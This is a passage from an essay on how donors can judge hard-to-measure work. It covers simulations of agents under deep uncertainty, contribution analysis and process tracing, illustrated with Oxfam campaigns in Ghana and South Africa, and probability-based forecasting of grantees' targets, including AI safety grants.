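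The essay gives no test for whether an investigation has been reasonable, so a donor could delay endlessly or make only a token search. One possible test is whether an affordable study might change the donor's decision. Many neglected questions about animal welfare would pass, but probably few about the distant future, where more money may not make the effects predictable.

### Agents that never learn

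People learn by trying things as well as by doing research, so an agent that avoids whatever it can't assess may never learn to assess it. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulations to press this objection against DiGiovanni's broader argument that people are too clueless for impartial altruism to guide their choices. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic AI model, wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori chose the line of argument, reproduced the results and endorsed them.

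In the first simulation, agents could choose among ten projects whose true values averaged zero, or take a safe option that was always worth zero. Each time an agent tried a project, it received a noisy reading of the project's value. One agent began with a single set of probabilities. Two others began with a range, in which the average project might be worth anything from −1.5 to 1.5.

One of these two, the defaulter, tried a project only if its worst-case estimate was above zero. The other, the free-picker, chose at random among the options it could not rule out. Over 500 rounds, the free-picker earned an average of 670, about the same as the 661 earned by the agent with a single set of probabilities. An agent that knew the best project from the start would have earned about 770. The defaulter earned nothing because it never acted in any of the 300 runs.

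The defaulter's result was largely predictable without a simulation, because its worst-case estimate for every project began at −1.5 and only trying a project could change that. The free-picker's result is more informative. It began with eleven options it could not rule out and had fewer than two left, on average, by round 100. The wide range of probabilities did little harm by itself. The defaulter failed because it chose to do nothing when it could not rank a project against doing nothing.

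The second simulation removed the feedback, so agents chose once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never learned the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin. This follows from the design, since the guesses had no connection to the truth, but it supports DiGiovanni's position in one case. If a donor's best guess about the far future contains no information, acting on it gains nothing.

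A third model compares staying with a familiar activity, worth 1 unit a round, with trying an unfamiliar one. The new activity turns out to be worth 2 units a round with probability p. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and goes back to the familiar activity, having also missed one round of it. Trying the new activity therefore gains 1 unit in each of T rounds if it goes well and costs 51 if it goes badly. It is worth trying if

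p × T > (1 − p) × 51

With 100 rounds left, trying the activity is better only if p is above 34 per cent, but with 500 rounds left, p need only be above 9 per cent. Someone who can say only that p lies between 15 and 90 per cent should therefore try the activity if there are 500 rounds left, because the whole range is above 9 per cent. With 100 rounds left, the same person can't tell whether trying it is better.

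In the first of three replies to dan.pandori, DiGiovanni said that the argument from cluelessness was never a case for inaction. On that argument, impartial altruism gives no reason to prefer any option, including doing nothing, and people are free to act for other reasons. This is a good answer to the first simulation, and dan.pandori conceded that the original argument does not strongly favour inaction.

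DiGiovanni's second reply was that learning something new is much easier than learning everything that determines whether an action does more good than harm. In the third model, one try reveals everything that matters, but a funder that tries ministry reform may learn how officials respond and still not know how the reform will affect the country in fifty years.

The third reply was that nobody knows how many rounds are left. If T could be anything from 100 to 500 in the example above, someone with the same range for p can no longer say that trying the new activity is better. More learning may also take a very long time to bring benefits, and the attempts to learn may do harm in the meantime.

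dan.pandori answered that information which reduces ignorance should still help to rule out some options, and thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard the long-term effects are to learn. dan.pandori also asked what evidence could persuade DiGiovanni that people can predict them. Better forecasts over five or ten years would be some evidence, but they would not show that forecasts over centuries are possible.

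Unlike the defaulter, a donor who follows bracketing would buy bed nets despite their unclear total effects if the comparison was clear for the children who would get them. Each year the donor would learn more about nets but nothing more about ministry reform, so the reform could remain too unclear to count. The donor can therefore still fall into the learning trap in the areas they set aside, even while doing a lot of good elsewhere.

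Bracketing recommends trying the reform if the plan of trying it and stopping when it fails is better for everyone affected, taken together, at every probability in the range. The choice is harder when learning requires a sacrifice now that its later benefits may not make up for.

Suppose a funder can buy nets that do 10 units of good, or pay for a study of ministry reform and carry out the reform only if the study supports it. The second plan is worth between 1 and 60 units to the ministry's patients. The nets are clearly better for the children who would get them, and the study is clearly better for the patients, but it is unclear which is better for the two groups together. Bracketing then permits the study without recommending it, and a funder used to buying nets may go on buying them.

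Kollin and colleagues concede a similar problem in the version of their rule for sequences of choices. Information gathered now might make the comparison clear for more beneficiaries later, but the rule "may not always recommend gathering such information", even when gathering it seems necessary. They suggest that other versions might do better but have not worked one out. Until someone does, a funder who follows bracketing needs a separate reason to pay for research on the effects that bracketing sets aside.

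## Evaluating policy work that cannot be randomized

Funders can rarely test ministry reform in a randomized trial, because a country has only one health ministry. Evaluators most often propose assessing such work by other methods, so that its effects no longer count as zero.

Most of these methods are forms of theory-based evaluation. The evaluator writes down the project's theory of change, the steps by which it is supposed to reach its goal, and looks for evidence that each step happened and led to the next. For the ministry campaign, the steps might be a report on wasted money, press coverage, a minister's decision, a new budget and better-stocked clinics.

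Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, explains that these evaluations usually try to explain a result rather than measure a project's net effect. They are meant more to help improve a programme than to settle whether it should continue or grow. They are therefore of limited use to a funder choosing between nets and reform, who needs to know roughly how large each effect is.

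Official guidance still accepts these methods. The Magenta Book, the British government's guide to evaluation, allows them where a comparison group is impractical, but says evaluators should test the links in the chain and rule out other explanations. A 2012 report by Elliot Stern and colleagues for DFID recommended choosing a method to suit the question and the programme, instead of treating trials as the standard for everything.

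### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for programmes where experiments are not possible. *Contribution Analysis* (2008), his short guide for the agricultural research initiative ILAC, divides the method into six steps.

The evaluator first chooses a question that can be answered, which is often whether it is reasonable to conclude that the campaign made a difference, since it may be impossible to tell how much of the improvement it caused. At this stage the evaluator also decides how sure the funder needs to be, lists the other likely influences and considers whether a project of this size could plausibly matter. If it couldn't, there is little point in continuing the evaluation.

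In step two the evaluator writes out the theory of change, with the assumptions behind each link and the ways it could fail. Mayne's example is a project that trained agricultural research organisations in planning and evaluation. The organisations were supposed to try the new methods, make them routine, manage their resources better and eventually run more effective farming programmes. One risk Mayne listed was that the new evaluation systems would become a burden.

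In step three, the evaluator gathers the existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences. In step four, the evaluator combines this into a "contribution story" and looks for its weakest links. Step five is to collect new evidence on those links, for example by surveying officials or comparing places where the programme ran differently. In step six, the evaluator revises the story and returns to step four if it is still weak.

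Mayne would credit a programme with a contribution if its theory was sound, it carried out its activities and the expected results followed. The evaluator must also show that other influences mattered little, or give them their share of the credit.

Contribution analysis takes the least work for projects that were already easiest to assess, because the work required depends on what is already known. In a vaccination programme, the evaluator may only need to confirm that children got their vaccines, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccination makes children immune. The number of vaccinations works like a surrogate outcome. No comparable research shows how many laws result from 50 meetings with legislators, so an evaluator of a lobbying campaign has to follow the causal chain much further.

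The method also makes it easy for evaluators to confirm the theory they started with. They begin with the project's own account and, until step five, collect little new information except from people who run the project and perhaps some experts. Mayne expected the revised story to be "stronger and more credible" than the first, but good evidence can also show the story is wrong.

### Weighing each piece of evidence

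Process tracing deals with this problem more directly. The evaluator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the project had mattered, and how likely if it had not. Political scientists had used the method for decades before evaluators took it up, according to *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*.

Suppose a group campaigned to change a law, and the law changed. Before looking at the details, an evaluator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the campaign was responsible, then finds the campaign's own wording in the bill. The wording would appear 60 per cent of the time if the campaign had changed the law, and 10 per cent of the time if it had not, since legislators sometimes borrow a phrase for something they already meant to do.

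Out of 100 such cases, the campaign would have changed the law in 30, and its wording would appear in 18 of those. It would also appear in 7 of the other 70. The wording therefore appears in 25 cases, and the campaign was responsible in 18 of them:

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

The evaluator's confidence that the campaign changed the law should now rise from 30 to 72 per cent. If the wording had been missing, it should have fallen to 16 per cent.

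A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the 72 per cent to 94 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. An official's statement that the campaign was influential adds much less if the official is inferring this from the wording.

Evaluators often skip the numbers and sort evidence into four kinds, which *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (Punton and Welle, 2015) illustrates with a real campaign:

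| Kind of evidence | If the evaluator finds it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly supports the claim | Slightly weakens it |
| Hoop | Slightly supports the claim | Nearly rules it out |
| Smoking gun | Nearly confirms the claim | Slightly weakens it |
| Doubly decisive | Nearly confirms the claim | Nearly rules it out |

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true. For example, a campaign can only have caused a decision if it started before officials made the decision.

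### Ghana's health insurance figures

The campaign in that guide called for free health care for everyone in Ghana. Its members thought the national health insurance scheme was a poor way to provide this, and proposed funding care from taxes and other sources. Oxfam GB, the British branch of the charity Oxfam, commissioned an evaluation by process tracing, which Stedman-Bryce carried out in January 2013 (*Effectiveness Review*, 2013).

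In 2011 Oxfam and several Ghanaian organisations published a report that put coverage by Ghana's national health insurance scheme as low as 18 per cent of the population, compared with the official figure of 67 per cent. The National Health Insurance Authority, which runs the scheme, later changed how it counted active members, and the official figure fell to 34 per cent. An evaluation could test whether the authority made this change because of pressure from the campaign or was going to revise its method anyway.

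NHIA first responded with a public statement calling the report "replete with factual inaccuracies, hearsay and innuendoes". But the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that, at a later meeting in Geneva, the senior health official who led Ghana's delegation described the report as "actually very helpful" and said it had "prompted us to revise our figures".

Punton and Welle treat the official's statement as a smoking gun. They think the delegation would have been unlikely to say this if the report had made no difference, especially after the authority had dismissed it. They have high confidence that the campaign brought about the revision.

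That seems right, although the evidence is a little weaker than the label suggests. The campaign's coordinator was at the meeting, and officials sometimes give campaigners credit out of courtesy. On the other hand, it was embarrassing to admit that the official figure had been about twice the true one. We can't tell from the statement whether the authority would have corrected its figures a year or two later without the report.

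A second claim was that the campaign had made Ghanaian organisations better at working together. They might already have been doing so, or another campaign might have brought them together. There had been little coordinated advocacy before the report came out, which counts against the first explanation but not the second. Advocacy then increased, and campaign members had attended a briefing on the findings. These are only weak evidence, and Punton and Welle express "reasonable confidence" in the claim.

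Neither claim shows that anyone's health improved. The revised figure was at most a step towards free care, and process tracing can't establish that free care was the right goal. A critic at the Center for Global Development cited three studies in which the insurance scheme had increased the use of key health services and protected people financially. A campaign can have a clear influence on a government and still push it towards a worse policy, though these studies don't show that free care would have been worse.

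### A climate campaign in South Africa

According to Oxfam GB's *How are effectiveness reviews carried out?*, the charity has evaluated random samples of its mature projects every year since 2011. Choosing at random prevents a charity from reviewing only its successes. One of the projects selected was a climate campaign in South Africa before the United Nations conference in Durban in late 2011. The findings were more mixed than those on Ghana.

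Jack and McKenzie (2012), in *South Africa Climate Change Advocacy Programme Impact Assessment*, examined four aims. The first was for the government to produce a strong, funded plan for adapting to climate change that helped poor people. The government's White Paper included an adaptation plan and mentioned women and small-scale producers, but it did not clearly allocate money.

There was good evidence that Oxfam had some influence on the document. Wording from at least one of its submissions appeared in the published version, and the official who led the drafting recognised Oxfam's participation as vocal and strong. But the document could also reflect the influence of the many other organisations that took part in the very open consultation, and South African ones may have carried more weight than an international charity. Jack and McKenzie concluded that Oxfam had made a "notable contribution"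 but was one of many contributors.

Oxfam GB's *Process Tracing*, the draft protocol for these reviews, gives copied campaign text as an example of a "signature", something that "unequivocally points to one of the hypothesised causes". That description is too strong for copied text, which shows that the drafters read the submission and found a phrase useful, but they may have decided on the policy before they read it.

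The other aims were harder to assess. One was for South Africa to run an inclusive conference that contributed to a fair, ambitious and legally binding climate deal. The evaluators could not trace a clear causal link from a small campaign to such a result. Another was for African organisations to speak for themselves, and Oxfam was a major supporter of two networks that did. But the evaluators thought both networks would have been active at the conference without Oxfam's support, so Oxfam can claim much less credit for their presence.

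Jack and McKenzie recommended that Oxfam write simpler aims, on a scale its campaigns could plausibly affect. The Durban aims probably were too grand, and simpler ones would make the next evaluation easier. But campaigners who follow this advice may also stop attempting work if they could never prove how much it contributed to the result.

Oxfam GB's scoring adds to that pressure. A project gets the top score for an outcome if the outcome happened in full and the project made a crucial contribution. It gets a lower score for an important contribution to an outcome that happened only in part. The score does not depend on how important the outcome is, so a campaign that wins a minor concession outright can score higher than one that helps achieve half of a major reform. The protocol partly guards against this by having people involved in the project choose up to three outcomes that they consider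 most significant, though they might also favour outcomes that went well.

### How much a campaign mattered

*Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the London research institute IIED, acknowledges that process tracing "cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention". *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) combines the two methods in its title and describes the result as a shift from assessing impact to assessing confidence about impact.

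The value of a campaign to a funder can depend heavily on how much it changed the outcome. Oxfam's *A Healthy influence* describes a campaign for health spending before Zambia's 2011 election. It claims that Oxfam's $83,000 "helped bring about" a $126 million rise in the health budget. If the campaign caused the whole rise, each dollar produced about $1,500 of health spending. If it made the rise only 1 percentage point more likely, each dollar produced about $15 in expectation. The election also brought a new party to power, which might have spent more on health anyway. "Helped bring about" is compatible with any of these possibilities.

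The invented campaign has the same problem. The evaluator was 72 per cent confident that it had changed the law. Suppose the new clause does between 5 and 50 units of good. The campaign's expected value is then between 3.6 and 36. Proof that the campaign was responsible would only change that range to between 5 and 50, so most of the uncertainty is about the value of the clause, which the evaluator can't learn from the wording of the bill.

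Process tracing also usually starts from a result that has already happened. Suppose a funder backs 20 similar campaigns, two of which succeed, and evaluators prove that the funder's money was decisive in both. The average campaign is still worth only a tenth of a success. A funder who reads only those two evaluations will overestimate the average campaign, as would someone who judged all think tanks by the one in Delhi. Randomly selecting which campaigns to evaluate helps avoid this, provided the evaluator also records the aims that failed.

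These methods can still improve a choice. A funder might treat ministry reform as worthless because nobody has measured it, then learn from them that officials used a campaign's proposals. With a rough idea of what the proposals were worth, the funder could estimate the reform's value and shrink that estimate towards what similar campaigns usually achieve.

### Whether the verdicts are reliable

Some evaluators who prefer quantitative methods regard theory-based evaluation as unreliable. Befani answers that stating probabilities, or at least levels of confidence such as "practically certain", lets others trace and repeat the evaluator's reasoning. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) uses the Ghana campaign to present a version of the method with explicit criteria for collecting and weighing evidence, meant to reduce confirmation bias.

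These are good reasons to expect better evaluations, but they are arguments from the people who developed the method, not measurements of how well it works. A direct test would be to have several evaluators judge the same files independently, then compare their verdicts. There seems to be little published evidence of this kind.

Such a test would be useful because the answer depends so heavily on judgement. Suppose a second evaluator thinks the campaign's wording in the invented bill is a stock phrase that had a 30 per cent chance of appearing anyway, rather than 10 per cent. Confidence that the campaign was responsible then falls from 72 to 46 per cent, even though both evaluators applied the formula correctly to the same document. If they write their figures down, they can at least see what they disagree about.

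The Ghana case can't show how well process tracing guards against bias towards a favoured theory. Punton and Welle pass on the advice to specify tests before collecting evidence, but they applied the four labels to a finished evaluation that had used a different version of the method. Someone who already has the Geneva quotation can easily design a test that it will pass. Punton and Welle also concede that evaluators will sometimes have to construct tests afterwards, because they can't always know in advance what to look for.

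It is also unclear how often these evaluations change what gets funded. Oxfam's policy is that evaluations should inform strategic decisions (Oxfam, 2026), and Oxfam GB commissioned a review of 24 of its evaluations of policy and governance work from 2011 to 2017. Jack and McKenzie advised single-country programmes to consider alternatives to the UN climate conferences. This advice could have redirected some spending, but there seems to be no public record of whether it did. GiveWell did stop funding the chlorine dispensers after a survey, but testing water is much easier than finding out why a minister changed a policy.

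### Putting a probability on each target

A donor can learn something with less effort by checking whether a grantee achieved its goals. In 2026 an adviser to large donors proposed that a donor and grantee agree in writing on a handful of targets before the donor sends any money. The grantee gives a probability for each target, and once a year they both score the results, including the failures. The adviser thinks this should take the grantee about half a day.

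The proposal is aimed especially at AI governance, where many donors in the Future Matters survey could not tell whether the work achieved anything. The adviser complains that charities report what they did instead of what changed. One grantee presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success, but when the adviser pressed it, the grantee admitted that only a fifth had led to even partial action.

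The adviser's main example is an American climate advocacy group, which agreed to these targets, among others, in 2025:

| Target | Group's estimate of success |
|---|---|
| Protect the subsidy for the Energy Department's loan programme and defend the department's other funding | 25% |
| Protect access to tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the House | 20% |
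| Pass the same act in the Senate | 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill to reform permits | 65% |

The five probabilities add up to two, so a donor who later saw two successes and three failures would know that the group had done about as well as it expected. Without the probabilities, the donor might see the same record as a disappointment, or the group might report only the two successes.

The estimates also make it harder to exaggerate. A fundraiser who promises five impressive victories has to admit that some are unlikely. If a group gives every target a 95 per cent chance, the adviser questions whether it is being ambitious enough. The adviser cares more about whether the probabilities were realistic than about the number of successes, and would keep funding difficult work that missed its targets.

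Donors can't tell from a few results whether a group's targets were realistic, though. Even a group that sets 20 independent targets, and correctly gives itself a 30 per cent chance of meeting each, could meet as few as two or as many as ten. Donors would need to pool results from many grants to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

Scoring can also bring the original bias back. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. An honest group whose targets each have a 95 per cent chance of success will average about 0.05, while an equally honest group with targets at 30 per cent will average 0.21. If a donor rewards better scores alone, groups will choose predictable targets. The adviser's suspicion of very safe targets is a partial safeguard, but someone must still judge which targets are worth attempting.

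The choice of what to count also matters. The former head of the advocacy group who wanted funders to pay for more lobbying has suggested they start with measures such as meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage and edits to bills. The donor adviser would reject meetings, because a group can hold many without changing anything. Both would count language in a bill, which is better evidence of influence, but evaluators would still have to estimate the value of the change.

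The most serious gap is that the climate group estimated the chance of each result, but not its own effect on that chance. If permit reform had a 63 per cent chance of passing without the group and a 65 per cent chance with it, the group added 2 percentage points. A donor who saw the bill pass might credit the group with far more. Asking for two probabilities, one with the grant and one without, would improve this.

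### Forecasting the results of AI safety grants

In forecasts updated in July 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated each of several AI safety projects' chance of reaching a defined result at different levels of funding, including no money from the donor considering the grant. The difference between the forecasts with and without the donor's money is an estimate of how much that money would raise the project's chance of reaching the result.

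That difference can be small even for a good project. Timaeus, for example, had already become part of Resolution, so FutureSearch thought a small extra grant would have much less effect alongside large institutional funding. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, had raised about $52,000 elsewhere, so the work would have had some money even if the grant had been refused. A donor who looked only at the chance of success with the grant would miss this.

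The results had to be easy to verify, and most were due by the end of 2028. Forethought, a research group, needed two official documents from governments or leading AI companies to cite its new work as a basis for action. ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, needed 250 of them to sign up, roughly twice the number it had. PauseAI US, another advocacy group, needed at least ten members of Congress to sign a single document.

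Strict criteria prevent arguments about whether a forecast came true, but they can miss much of a project's value. Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and FutureSearch believed that many AI companies and government institutes already used them privately. Private use would not count, because the criteria required two organisations to name the tools publicly in an official evaluation, which companies seldom do. FutureSearch described this requirement, rather than the tools' usefulness, as the main obstacle to success.

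In its July update, FutureSearch slightly lowered many of its forecasts because governments and AI companies rarely give formal credit to outside groups. The change had little to do with how useful the projects were.

This would not affect the ranking if every group received formal credit in proportion to its influence. But some groups work in public while others advise officials in private, and advocates who claim credit openly can damage the relationships they depend on. A donor who ranked projects by these forecasts would therefore tend to favour public work, and groups that knew about the ranking would have a reason to pursue citations and signatures.

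A donor could instead ask independent evaluators to interview officials in confidence and judge whether the officials had used a group's work. Private influence could then count, but forecasters would have to predict the evaluators' judgement, and different evaluators might disagree. The accuracy of the forecasts is not yet known because most of the deadlines are still two years away.
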